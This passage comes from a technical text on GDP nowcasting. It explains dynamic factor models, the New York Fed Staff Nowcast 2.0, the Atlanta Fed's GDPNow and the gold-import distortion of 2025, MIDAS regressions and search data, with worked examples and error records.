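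Central banks publish such breakdowns. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York does so for its DFM, the Staff Nowcast. In one week of May 2019, the model's estimate of second-quarter growth fell by 0.4 points to 1.4 percent. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) attributes most of the fall to weak durable goods orders. In a week of August 2021, retail sales subtracted 0.39 points from the third-quarter estimate, a manufacturing survey 0.14 and housing starts 0.11, according to investingLive's *NY Fed Nowcast estimate for 3Q growth lowered to 3.5% from 3.8%* (2021). Better news on industrial production and building permits, among others, offset about half of these losses.

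### Missing values and the ragged edge

An unpublished figure produces no news, so the filter skips that series for that month. This is equivalent to giving the missing figure infinite idiosyncratic variance, which makes its gain zero.

If a whole month has no data yet, the transition equation supplies the estimate. After the retail sales release, the estimate is 0.8 with a variance of 0.36, so the next month's estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Its variance is 0.81 × 0.36 + 0.19 = 0.48, so the uncertainty grows as the forecast moves beyond the latest data. New figures also improve the estimates for earlier months. The Kalman smoother computes these revised estimates in a second pass that runs backwards through the sample.

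Early figures can matter even when they are poor measures of activity. For example, a business survey with a loading of only 0.5 and an idiosyncratic variance of 0.75 has a weight of 1.0 in the GDP nowcast if it is the month's first release, but only 0.27 if it comes after retail sales and factory output, because those two already provide most of the information it could add.

The same method works with very uneven panels. In *Tracking the economy at high frequency*, Bajaña-Villagómez, García-Albán and colleagues (2025) build a weekly index for Ecuador from 17 official series. GDP is published about 105 days after the quarter ends, while counts of newly registered firms are available after a week. They divide every month into four "pseudo-weeks", so every quarter has twelve and the equations linking weekly to quarterly figures stay the same.

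### Tying quarterly GDP to monthly growth

The factors are monthly and GDP is quarterly. The usual solution is to imagine an unobserved monthly GDP whose average over three months gives the quarterly figure. In logarithms, quarterly growth is then approximately

(1/3) × [(ln Y[t] + ln Y[t−1] + ln Y[t−2]) − (ln Y[t−3] + ln Y[t−4] + ln Y[t−5])]

where t is the quarter's last month. Pairing each month with the one three months earlier gives three differences, and each difference is the sum of three monthly growth rates. Adding them up and expressing all growth at annual rates gives

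quarterly growth = (1/9) × (g[t] + 2g[t−1] + 3g[t−2] + 2g[t−3] + g[t−4])

The weights 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 add up to 9, so steady monthly growth of 2 percent a year means quarterly growth of 2 percent a year. If the growth rates are not annualised, the fraction in front is 1/3.

The next table shows what happens if growth is 3 points higher, at an annual rate, in a single month.

| Month of extra growth | Effect on first-quarter growth | Effect on second-quarter growth |
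|---|---|---|
| November | +0.33 | 0 |
| December | +0.67 | 0 |
| January | +1.00 | 0 |
| February | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| March | +0.33 | +0.67 |

A third of the weight falls on months before the quarter starts, which is one reason a nowcast can be informative from the first day of the quarter. Stronger-than-expected data for March raise the nowcast for the second quarter twice as much as the nowcast for the first.

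GDP enters the panel as a monthly series with values only in March, June, September and December. The filter treats the other eight months as missing. Because each GDP figure depends on five months of growth, the state has to contain the current factors and those of the four previous months.

### Estimating the model on an incomplete panel

The filter needs values for Λ, A and the variances. Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small gave the approach its modern form in 2008 with a two-step method. They first extracted principal components from the part of the panel without gaps and used regressions to estimate the loadings and the factors' dynamics. They then ran the Kalman filter on the whole panel, including its ragged edge.

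Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno later showed how to estimate the whole model at once by maximum likelihood when any value may be missing. Their method is a version of the EM algorithm used to fill gaps in FRED-MD, except that the Kalman smoother estimates the factors and their uncertainty. The regressions that update the parameters use only published values and allow for the factors being estimates. A series that began ten years ago can therefore enter the model without shortening the history used for the others. Bańbura and Modugno also worked out the news weights for several releases at once.

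*Just Released* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) traces the New York Fed's first model to the work of Giannone, Reichlin and Small. Bok, Giannone and colleagues (2018) describe that model in full. Adams, Bok and colleagues (2018) made its MATLAB code public in *Opening the Toolbox*, and anyone who wants to build such a model can start from that code.

### The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0

The New York Fed launched its nowcast in April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021. The New York Fed (2023) cites uncertainty around the pandemic as the reason and announced a redesigned model in September 2023. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, explain the new version, whose measurement equation is

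x[t] = μ + ι × trend[t] + Λf[t] + e[t]

The panel has 35 series starting in January 1985, far fewer than FRED-MD. GDP, gross domestic income and unit labour costs are quarterly. The other 32 series include payrolls, purchasing managers' surveys, retail sales, housing starts, trade and consumer prices. The old model used almost the same list but estimated its parameters on only the latest 15 years.

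Every series loads on a global factor. Groups of related series also load on one of three other factors, called soft (for surveys), labour and nominal. A fifth factor, for COVID, operates only from March to September 2020. The transition equation includes four lags of all the factors and lets one factor affect later values of another, which the old model ruled out.

The trend is a random walk that enters the equations for output growth (ι is 1 for those series and 0 for the rest). It lets the model capture the gradual decline in average growth since the early 2000s. Without it, the model's nowcasts would keep reverting towards an average that includes the faster growth of the 1980s and 1990s.

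The remaining changes concern the size of shocks. Each factor shock is

σ[t] × s[t] × (a standard normal draw)

and each idiosyncratic shock has the same form. The logarithm of σ² follows a random walk, as in the UC-SV model of inflation, so volatility can rise for years at a time. The outlier term s normally equals 1 but can take a value between 2 and 5 in a single month.

An outlier term raises or lowers the weight of a release, depending on which shock it multiplies. The table shows this for the retail sales example, now with news of −5, assuming that all of the factor's variance comes from this month's shock.

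| How the model classifies the surprise | Factor variance | Idiosyncratic variance | Weight | Change in nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 1 | 0.36 | 1.60 | −8.0 |
| Outlier in this series, s = 5 | 1 | 9 | 0.17 | −0.8 |
| Outlier in the factor, s = 5 | 25 | 0.36 | 2.44 | −12.2 |

The model can give almost no weight to an unusual movement in a single series. But when related series all collapse together, it attributes the surprise to their common factor, and its estimates change more than those of an ordinary DFM would.

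Almuzara and colleagues estimate the model with Bayesian methods, using a Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly draws a possible history of the factors given the parameters, then new parameters given that history. The spread of the draws gives probability bands that cover uncertainty about both the parameters and the factors. The staff re-estimate the parameters at the start of each quarter and update the nowcast every Friday.

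### Its reconstructed record

Almuzara and colleagues tested the new model on the data vintages available each week from 2006 onwards. The table gives mean squared errors against BEA's advance GDP estimate.

| Date of nowcast | New model, 2006Q2–2019Q4 | Old model, 2006Q2–2019Q4 | New model, 2020Q4–2023Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 2.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| One month before | 1.5 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
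| Day before | 1.3 | 1.5 | 7.7 |

Before the pandemic, the redesign improved the forecasts only just before the GDP release, when it cut the RMSE by about 7 percent, from 1.22 to 1.14 points. A month earlier, the old model was slightly better. Measured against BEA's third estimate, the final MSE was 2.1 for the redesigned model and 2.5 for the old one, a similar gain in RMSE terms. These differences are small for a sample of 55 quarters, and the paper doesn't compare either model with an autoregression or a survey, so we can't tell whether either beats a simple forecast.

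The old model also did better in the fourth quarter of 2008, the worst quarter of the sample. Its reconstructed final nowcast was −3.6 percent, compared with −2.6 percent for the new model and an advance estimate of −3.8 percent. Later releases put the fall at more than 8 percent, far larger than either model's nowcast. Both reconstructions used designs chosen years after that recession, so a forecaster in 2008 might not have built either model.

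The MSE of 7.7 for late 2020 to early 2023 means a typical miss of about 2.8 percentage points the day before the release. The largest miss was for the first quarter of 2022, when the nowcast was 4.1 percent and GDP fell by 1.4 percent. That quarter accounts for 39 percent of the total squared error. The second and fourth quarters of 2021, when growth was 3.7 points higher than the nowcast in each, account for another 35 percent.

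A constant forecast of 2 percent growth for all ten quarters, which uses no data, would have had an MSE of about 9.0. The nowcast's RMSE was only 7 percent lower than the constant forecast's RMSE. The rise in the nowcast's MSE from 6.5 to 7.7 with an extra month of data is weaker evidence against the model, because the difference adds up to about 12 over ten quarters, less than the squared error in the second quarter of 2021 alone.

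### The nowcast for spring 2020

The new model did not exist in 2020, so the path in the next table is also a reconstruction. All figures are annualized growth rates for the second quarter of 2020.

| Date | Main cause of the change | Nowcast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | – | 1.4 |
| 3 April | new parameters, including the COVID factor | −2.2 |
| Mid-April | two regional manufacturing surveys | −16.4 |
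| Early May | April employment | −143.1 |
| Next update | a less bad survey and revised outlier terms | −105.4 |
| Late July | May labour data and further outlier revisions | −36.6 |

BEA's advance estimate was −32.9 percent and its third estimate −31.4 percent. The final nowcast was therefore close for so extreme a quarter, but the earlier nowcasts were erratic. An annual rate below −100 percent is impossible, because GDP would have to become negative, but the model's equation for GDP is linear in the factors and can predict such a rate. Payrolls had fallen by about 20 million in one month, and several labour series collapsed together, so the model treated the fall as common to the economy and extrapolated from it.

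The nowcast for the third quarter moved in the opposite direction, rising from −54.1 percent at the start to +38.0 percent when the May labour data came out and +51.0 percent on 2 July. Re-estimating the parameters in July lowered it to +27.0 percent. The final nowcast was +24.9 percent, below the advance estimate of +33.1 percent.

*Reintroducing the New York Fed Staff Nowcast* (2023), the Liberty Street Economics post on the relaunch, presents this episode as evidence of the model's flexibility. But the reconstruction relies on hindsight, because it introduces the COVID factor on 1 April 2020, when nobody could have known that the factor would be useful or should end in September. Almuzara and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques are newer than much of the test period.

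The old model's live nowcasts are a fairer record of what forecasters had at the time. On 11 September 2020 its nowcast for the third quarter was 15.6 percent, according to FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast unchanged at 15.6% for Q3* (2020). The new model's reconstruction for early September was 25.3 percent, so the redesign would have roughly halved the error. It would not have helped for the second quarter of 2021, when the advance estimate was 6.5 percent. The new model's final nowcast was 2.8 percent, while MNI's *NY Fed GDP Nowcast* gives a live figure of 3.7 percent.

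Damping the response to extreme data can make a nowcast less accurate. *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes* (2024) found that a flexible non-linear model reacted less than a linear one to the April 2020 figures. A weaker reaction helps when forecasting the quarters after a shock. In nowcasting, however, the monthly data already reflect part of the shock, and the extreme figures may be right.

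A neural network can also replace the linear equations. In *Bridging Dynamic Factor Models and Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Nowcasting GDP* (2024), a hybrid of the two had an MSE of 0.99 for South Korean GDP in the first three quarters of 2020, compared with 4.63 for a DFM. Three quarters are too few to show that the hybrid would do better in another crisis.

### Live nowcasts since 2023

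In *GDP Forecasting* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), the economist Jeremy Horpedahl compared the relaunched New York Fed nowcast with three other forecasts of the advance estimate of GDP. These were the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow, which adds up forecasts of GDP's components; the prediction market Kalshi; and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. Over the nine quarters to early 2025, the New York Fed's nowcast tied for most accurate twice and was never the most accurate on its own. Including it in an average of the forecasts made the average less accurate.

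Horpedahl later noted in Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Forecasts for 2025Q4* (2026) that the New York Fed's nowcast, like the survey, considerably understated growth in the middle quarters of 2025, and called it a "very terrible predictor" in a July 2026 post, Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Growth in the Second Quarter* (2026). The ranking changes slightly with the vintage of GDP data used for scoring. On the latest revised figures for 14 quarters, the St. Louis Fed's nowcast, not New York's, had the largest average error of the five forecasts in Economist Writing Every Day's *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?*

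The next table compares some of the New York Fed's published nowcasts with the first official figure.

| Quarter | When published | Nowcast (%) | First GDP figure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023Q4 | latest before the release | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 2025Q1 | latest before the release | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| 2025Q3 | mid-September 2025 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 2025Q4 | after the third-quarter GDP release | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 2026Q1 | before the release | 2.4 | 2.0 |

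4Lights' *GDP nowcast, Q4, 2023* recorded the nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2023 half an hour before the GDP release. The nowcast missed by 0.9 points but was closer than economists' median forecasts, which were around 2.0 percent according to Van Nostrand's *Economy Statement* (2024). The nowcast for the third quarter of 2025 comes from investingLive's *New York Fed GDP Nowcast edges higher to 2.1%* (2025), and later data may have improved it before GDP came out. 4Lights' *GDP Nowcast* gives the figure for the following quarter.

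All four forecasts for that quarter in Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Forecasts for the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) were too high. They were well above 2 percent, while BEA put growth at 1.4 percent and later cut that to 0.5 percent. The New York Fed's nowcast for the first quarter of 2026 missed by only a little. Newsquawk's *NY Fed GDP Nowcast (Q1 2026)* reported 2.36 percent, and BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 2.0 percent.

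Better forecasts were available in at least one recent quarter. Before the release for the third quarter of 2026, GDPNow, Kalshi and the survey were all near 3.2 percent, and BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4 percent. The chart in Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) shows that the New York Fed was still updating its nowcast that October. Published figures for its accuracy may describe an earlier version of the model. Econbrowser's *Nowcasts of GDP and “Core GDP”* (2025) warns that error statistics from 2019 no longer apply after the redesign.

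### Factors that misread the data

A DFM links each series to GDP only through the factors, and sometimes that link is wrong. In early 2025, firms rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect. GDP measures domestic production, so the accounts subtract imports. But imports usually rise with demand, so a factor model presumably treats a surge in imports as a sign of stronger growth. The New York Fed's nowcast was 2.9 percentage points too high. GDPNow, which subtracts imports explicitly, ended at −1.5 percent, 1.2 points too low.

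Prices caused a similar problem in 2008. On 10 October, weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, the new model's reconstructed nowcast for the fourth quarter peaked at 2.7 percent because import prices had come in lower than expected. Cheaper imports may well accompany stronger growth in normal times, but that autumn they largely reflected collapsing world demand.

The panel may also lack an important series. Horpedahl attributes much of the nowcast's error for late 2025 to a drop in government spending, which none of the New York Fed's 35 series measures directly. GDPNow missed the drop too, so a different model structure would not have been enough without better data.

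Overlapping series cause another error. Suppose the second release in the earlier example nearly duplicates retail sales, with the same idiosyncratic component, and is also 1.0. It adds no information, so the factor estimate should stay at 0.8 with a variance of 0.36. A filter that assumes independent idiosyncratic components would raise the estimate to 0.98 and cut the variance to 0.22. The GDP nowcast would then be 0.35 points too high, and the filter would understate the part of the nowcast's uncertainty that comes from the factor by 22 percent.

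Group factors, such as the one for labour, reduce this double counting because they let the two payroll series in the New York panel move together with less effect on the global factor. Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues chose a simpler remedy for Ecuador, leaving out most of the detailed components and keeping only headline indicators.

### Bands that are too narrow

The Staff Nowcast's 68 percent band should contain the outcome about two times in three. At the end of the third quarter of 2020, the band was 2.7 points wide, or about 1.35 points either side of the nowcast. The outcome was 8.2 points from the nowcast, or roughly six standard deviations if the errors are normal. The bands for the second quarter were never more than 6.5 points wide, even while the nowcast moved by more than 100 points.

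The bands are narrow because they include uncertainty about the factors and parameters but not about the model's structure, such as whether it omits a factor or whether a loading has changed sign.

In July 2024 the 68 percent band ran from 0.3 to 3.3 percent around a nowcast of 1.8, according to investingLive's *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast growth estimate for Q2 growth falls*. Its half-width of 1.5 points matches the model's pre-pandemic RMSE two months before the release. A band that wide would have missed the outcome in six of the ten quarters from late 2020 to early 2023, about twice as often as a 68 percent band should. It would have missed two of the five later quarters in the table above, about as many as expected. A user can widen the band by replacing the model's standard deviation with the RMSE of its recent nowcasts, though this estimate is noisier.

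### Changes that no release caused

A news breakdown is easy to interpret only while the parameters stay fixed, because when the staff re-estimate the model, the nowcast can move without any new data. Almuzara and colleagues report that updates to parameters and outlier terms accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the nowcast's total movement in 2014–2019 and 19 percent in 2021–2022. Such updates caused most of the nowcast's drop from +51.0 to +27.0 percent in July 2020.

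The drifting trend and volatilities help the new model use data back to 1985. But its loadings and lag coefficients are constant, so a lasting change in a relation such as that between surveys and output would still bias the nowcast.

A forecaster can separate the two kinds of change by computing the nowcast with both the old and the new parameters on the same data, before adding the week's releases. A large gap between the two results is a reason to widen the published band and find out which loadings changed.

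## Nowcasting with bridge equations, mixed-frequency regressions and alternative data

The dynamic factor model does not use the fact that GDP is the sum of components such as consumption, investment and net exports. Some forecasters therefore estimate each component separately and add up the results. Others drop the factors and regress GDP directly on monthly, weekly or daily data, which may include internet searches and newspaper articles.

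### A bridge equation

A bridge equation is a regression of a quarterly figure on a monthly series that the forecaster has added up or averaged over the quarter. GDPNow, the nowcast of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, has many of them. Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, gives the one for investment in business structures other than mines and wells:

investment growth = 0.95 + 0.97 × 400 × ln(construction spending this quarter / construction spending last quarter)

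BEA uses monthly construction spending, adjusted for inflation, to estimate this part of GDP. If the two matched perfectly, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1.

Suppose the spending index was 100 in each month from April to June and 99 in July, and the forecaster expects 98.5 in August and 98 in September. The third-quarter total is 295.5, compared with 300 in the second quarter, so spending growth is −6.0 percent at an annual rate and the nowcast is 0.95 − 0.97 × 6.0 = −4.9 percent. If the August figure is 100 instead and expected growth in September stays the same, the nowcast rises to −1.0 percent. A 1.5 percent surprise in one month moves the nowcast by almost 4 percentage points, partly because it also raises the level expected for September.

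A bridge equation uses a figure for every month of the quarter, so the forecaster has to estimate any that are missing. GDPNow does this with a small dynamic factor model. In October 2025, its equation for monthly construction growth had a coefficient of 10.62 on the factor, plus four lags of construction growth. The factor for September was −0.31, which lowered that month's forecast by 3.3 points at an annual rate.

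### How GDPNow adds up 13 components

Patrick Higgins, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, developed GDPNow in 2011, and the bank put it online in 2014, according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025). The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate the factor and use it to forecast the monthly data that agencies have not yet published.
2. Use bridge equations to turn the monthly data into growth rates for detailed parts of GDP, and combine these into 13 components.
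3. Forecast most components a second time with a Bayesian vector autoregression that uses only earlier quarters of GDP data.
4. Average the two forecasts of each component, with weights based on past accuracy.
5. Weight the components by their shares of GDP and add them up.

In early October 2025, the bridge forecast for all business structures was −6.3 percent and the autoregression's was −1.7 percent. With weights of 87.5 and 12.5 percent, the average was −5.8 percent. Structures make up 2.9 percent of GDP, so they took about 0.17 points off the GDP nowcast.

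The weight on the bridge forecast usually rises during the quarter as monthly data arrive. The table shows this rise for the third quarter of 2025.

| Component | 31 July | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption of goods and of services | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Goods exports and imports | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Housing investment | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Business structures | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Inventories | 0.40 | 0.85 |
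| Intellectual property | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Federal government spending | 0.07 | 0.38 |

Federal spending has the lowest weight because the monthly data track it poorly. This helps explain why GDPNow missed the drop in government spending in late 2025 even though it forecasts that component separately.

The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* explains that staff make no judgemental adjustments and do not change the code during a quarter. The bank does not publish the code, but it publishes a spreadsheet with the source data, the coefficients and all past nowcasts, so anyone can trace a change in the nowcast or check how accurate past nowcasts were.

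### The error record

GDPNow's final nowcasts for 2011Q3–2025Q2 missed BEA's first estimate by 0.77 points on average, with an RMSE of 1.17 points. If the errors were normally distributed, an average miss of 0.77 would imply an RMSE of about 0.96. The actual RMSE is higher because a few very large misses account for much of the squared error.

GDPNow's average miss was 0.51 percentage points from 2014Q2 to 2019Q4 and 0.65 points from 2021Q1 to 2025Q1, according to *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025). The later figure uses a corrected version of the model for 2025Q1. A constant forecast equal to mean GDP growth would have had a much larger average error of roughly 1.7 points from late 2020 to mid-2025, when growth had a standard deviation of 2.14 points.

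Errors usually shrink as the release approaches, but they did so less reliably after the pandemic. Forecasts made 20 days ahead since 2021 were only about as accurate as forecasts made 80 days ahead in 2014–2019. Nowcasts for two recent quarters, taken from the Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries*, show how uneven the improvement can be.

| Time before the GDP release | Nowcast for 2025Q4 (%) | Nowcast for 2026Q1 (%) |
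|---|---|---|
| Five weeks | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Three weeks | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Nine or ten days | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| One day | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| First GDP estimate | 1.4 | 2.0 |

For 2025Q4 the nowcast improved steadily but was still 1.6 points too high at the end. One set of releases in late January, including trade figures, had lowered it by 1.2 points. For 2026Q1 the nowcast was exactly right five weeks before the release, and later data made it worse.

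### Comparison with professionals and the New York Fed

From 2011 to 2016, GDPNow's forecasts missed by an average of 0.56 percentage points and the *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists missed by 0.60, according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and Then* (2016). The comparison covers 19 quarters and uses GDPNow forecasts from about the same dates as the survey. Before the pandemic, GDPNow was somewhat less accurate than professional forecasters two and a half months before the GDP release and about as accurate within a month of it. The Atlanta Fed does not consider the overall record compelling evidence that the model beats professional forecasters.

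GDPNow has been more accurate since 2021. The next table gives average absolute errors for 2021Q1–2025Q2, omitting one quarter. The errors for components are in percentage points of GDP growth.

| Target | GDPNow, 20 days ahead | GDPNow, final | Blue Chip, 20 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.12 |
| Consumption | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Net exports | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
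| Inventories | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Fixed investment and government | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Twenty days ahead, GDPNow's error on GDP growth is 45 percent smaller than the Blue Chip consensus's, although their errors on the components are similar. If the component errors were normal and unrelated to one another, they would combine into a GDP growth error of about 1.3 points for GDPNow and 1.4 for Blue Chip. Both sets of component errors partly cancelled out, but GDPNow's did so far more. Some cancelling is natural because goods that a forecaster fails to count as imports are often also missing from the inventory forecast. But Higgins attributes GDPNow's extra cancelling to luck, so its whole lead may not last. Luck also explains why the final nowcast was no better than the one 20 days ahead, even though the error on consumption had nearly halved.

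Econbrowser's *Nowcasts Compared* (2020), citing a 2019 Deutsche Bank study, advises giving GDPNow more weight than the New York Fed's nowcast three weeks before a release in normal times. Since then, the more accurate nowcast has varied by quarter. It was GDPNow in the first quarter of 2025 and the New York Fed's a year later.

The two models again treated imports in opposite ways in early September 2025, when a trade report showed a jump in imports. The New York Fed's nowcast rose modestly, while the contribution of net exports in GDPNow fell from 0.69 points to less than 0.3. GDPNow's total did not change, because stronger data on consumption and equipment offset the decline.

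### Gold imports in early 2025

GDPNow relies on monthly data that measure the same thing as the corresponding GDP component, but in early 2025 the trade data stopped doing so. Klein (2025) noted that the Census Bureau's advance report of 28 February showed a one-month rise of 12 percent in goods imports and 33 percent in imports of industrial supplies. The nowcast fell that day from 2.3 to −1.5 percent, according to Mish's *How Did Gold Imports Exacerbate the Huge Decline in GDPNow Nowcast*. It reached a low of −3.7 percent on 1 April, when the Atlanta Fed estimated that net exports were subtracting 4.75 percentage points from growth.

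Much of the jump came from gold bars, which BEA excludes from exports and imports in GDP. *The Switch* (Higgins, 2025) reports that imports of these bars rose from $2.1 billion in November 2024 to $28.7 billion in January 2025. They were easy to miss because the Census Bureau files them under "finished metal shapes" within industrial supplies, and its line for gold hardly moved. BEA's measure of gold imports, published later the same morning, did include the bars.

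Higgins's estimate of the distortion is simple to check. Gold imports averaged $29.1 billion a month in January and February, $22.2 billion above their average for the previous quarter. If they had stayed at that level in March, the annualised increase would have been 12 × 22.2, or about $266 billion, which is 0.9 percent of the roughly $29.7 trillion annual US GDP at the time. GDP growth is quoted at an annual rate, so the effect on growth is four times as large, or 3.6 percentage points. The actual gap between the standard nowcast and one without gold was a little over half that, because the model used a lower figure for gold imports in March and did not yet give full weight to the monthly trade data.

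The Atlanta Fed corrected the model by subtracting gold from exports and imports before forecasting them. The advance report does not separate gold from other industrial supplies, so the new version leaves out industrial supplies until the full trade report is published about a week later. Because the Atlanta Fed has a rule against changing the model mid-quarter, it published the gold-adjusted nowcast alongside the standard one from 6 March and made it the standard on 30 April. Swiss customs data, which showed gold exports to the United States of $17.2 billion in January, would have given an earlier warning, but GDPNow does not use them.

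The final nowcasts were −2.7 percent for the standard version and −1.5 percent for the version adjusted for gold, while BEA's first estimate was −0.3 percent. Gold accounts for half of the 2.4-point miss, and inventories account for the rest. Both versions forecast that inventories would add 0.30 points to growth, but BEA's figure was 2.25. Drug companies had imported heavily before tariffs took effect, but the Census Bureau's data showed no matching rise in stocks, so BEA used its judgement to raise its March inventory estimate. Higgins put BEA's March figures for wholesalers into the model and found that they explained 0.8 to 1.0 points of the inventory miss.

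This error also affected the second-quarter nowcast, because GDP growth depends on the change in inventory investment and GDPNow's starting point was too low. When GDPNow was updated with BEA's figure in late June, the revision alone lowered the nowcast by about 1.1 points. A model that copies the statistical agency's method will go wrong whenever the agency departs from it.

### Putting the accounts inside a factor model

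A weakness of adding up separate forecasts is that no single model describes how the component errors are related, so the method gives no consistent probability band. O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, combine the two approaches at the New York Fed. They take GDP out of the factor model's panel, forecast six components with the model and calculate GDP growth as

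sum over components of (share of GDP × component growth)

Imports have a negative share, and the model forecasts the contribution of inventories directly. The table gives an invented example with approximate US shares.

| Component | Share (%) | Growth (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 68 | 2 | 1.36 |
| Fixed investment | 18 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Government | 17 | 1 | 0.17 |
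| Exports | 11 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Imports | −14 | 10 | −1.40 |
| Inventories | – | – | 0.50 |
| GDP | | | 1.61 |

If imports grow by 20 percent instead of 10, GDP growth falls to 0.21 percent unless inventories or spending also rise. The New York Fed's standard model instead raises its estimate of GDP growth when imports rise, and it gives little weight to consumption, which is two-thirds of GDP.

The panel has 43 series. The model includes a global factor, a temporary COVID factor, and one factor each for consumption, investment and trade. Consumption and trade figures are monthly, so the model can combine published months with forecasts of the remaining ones. The RMSE for annualised consumption growth falls from 2.3 percentage points at 22 weeks before the GDP release to 1.3 on the day before. It hardly improves for investment and government spending, which are published quarterly.

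In a real-time test over 2006Q2–2024Q4, the new model's RMSE was on average 15 percent lower than that of the New York Fed's current factor model, and a score of its full forecast distribution was 20 percent better. O'Keeffe and Petrova also compare the new model with GDPNow, but these gains are over the factor model only. They tried many versions of the model, including several treatments of inventories, and kept those that performed best over the same period, so future gains are likely to be smaller.

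Both models missed growth in the first quarter of 2025, which came after the test period, by about 2.9 points, in opposite directions. On 18 April the new model's nowcast was −3.16 percent and the standard model's was 2.58 percent, while actual growth was −0.3 percent. O'Keeffe and Petrova had already removed gold, so it did not cause their model's error. Their model subtracted the surge in other imports without predicting that most of those goods would turn up in inventories. They showed that cancelling the effect of the import surprises would give −0.79 percent, about half a point too low. The accounts determine whether each component is added or subtracted, but the forecaster still has to predict how the components move together.

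### Mixed-frequency regressions

Bridge equations require forecasts of the missing monthly values before they can forecast GDP. A mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression skips this step and regresses quarterly growth directly on the available monthly or daily values. Like the h-month regressions for monthly targets, it is a direct forecast, and it needs a separate equation for each date in the quarter.

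The difficulty is the number of coefficients. Thirty monthly series with 12 lags each would need 360, while US data since 1985 cover fewer than 170 quarters. MIDAS therefore makes the coefficients on one series follow a smooth curve. With four lags, numbered j = 0 to 3 from the latest month backwards, the simplest curve is a straight line:

coefficient[j] = θ0 + θ1 × (2j/3 − 1)

If θ0 = 0.25 and θ1 = −0.2, the coefficients are 0.45, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.05. A series with values of 2, 1, 0 and 1 then adds 1.27 to the forecast. The forecaster estimates only two numbers for each series, however many lags there are. With a three-parameter curve, the 30 series would need 90 coefficients, which is still too many for OLS.

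Andrii Babii, Eric Ghysels and Jonas Striaukas (2022) dealt with this by adding a penalty called the sparse-group lasso. It treats all the coefficients of one series as a group:

penalty = λ × [α × (sum of |β|) + (1 − α) × (sum over groups of √(sum of β² in the group))]

With α = 1, the penalty is the ordinary lasso, which may keep an arbitrary part of a series' lag curve. With α = 0, it keeps or drops whole series. For example, with λ = 1, α = 0.5 and two coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 if both belong to the same series and 0.7 if they belong to different series. The penalty therefore favors a few series with full lag curves, while the lasso part can still simplify each curve.

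*Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method beat dynamic factor models using exactly the same data when its developers applied it to US GDP. Three of that paper's four authors developed the method, so an independent replication would be valuable. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) offers some outside support for penalised regressions in general. For Singapore, these regressions and several other methods typically cut nowcast errors by 40 to 60 percent relative to a random walk, an autoregression and a factor model. That test ran from 2017 to mid-2023, so a few pandemic quarters may account for much of the gain.

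The 2025 paper extends the sparse-group lasso to 19 euro area countries and compares nowcasting euro area GDP directly with adding up national nowcasts. Thirty series for each country make 570 predictors, too many for one regression on euro area GDP. Pooling the countries in a panel with one set of coefficients gives 19 times as many observations. With N countries and T quarters, under the paper's assumptions, the bound on squared estimation error falls in proportion to 1/(N²T) with pooling, compared with 1/(NT) when the euro area total is regressed on total predictors.

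Pooling adds bias if countries respond differently to the same indicator, and the proof assumes that the countries' data are independent, which is plainly untrue of the euro area. In the empirical results, adding up national nowcasts was still more accurate than a direct nowcast, however Babii and colleagues weighted the countries. Including all 19 countries also worked better than using only Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Small economies have close links with the large ones, and some publish their figures sooner.

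### Internet searches and newspaper text

Search data are available within days, long before most official figures. Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, tested whether such data improve nowcasts of euro area GDP growth. The 1,776 series they used measure weekly search volumes by topic in six countries. They ranked the series by correlation with GDP growth and included the highest-ranked in a ridge regression with business surveys and industrial production, using a separate equation for each of the quarter's 13 weeks.

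Google search data improved the nowcasts during the first four weeks of the quarter, when no official data on it existed. The benefit quickly vanished after surveys arrived in week five. Industrial production for the quarter's first month followed in week nine. The pattern also held with the data vintages available at the time, although errors were larger. In the recession of 2008–09, nowcasts that included search data beat those based on official data alone.

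This is weak evidence that search data are worth buying or processing. The main test covers only nine quarters, from 2014 to early 2016, when euro area growth was steady. The equations use only data about the current quarter, so they leave out last quarter's GDP and surveys, which any forecaster has in week one. An autoregression would be a fairer benchmark at that point. As with targeted predictors, screening so many series also lets some useless ones through by chance. Ferrara and Simoni cite a German study in which adding searches to official data brought only limited gains.

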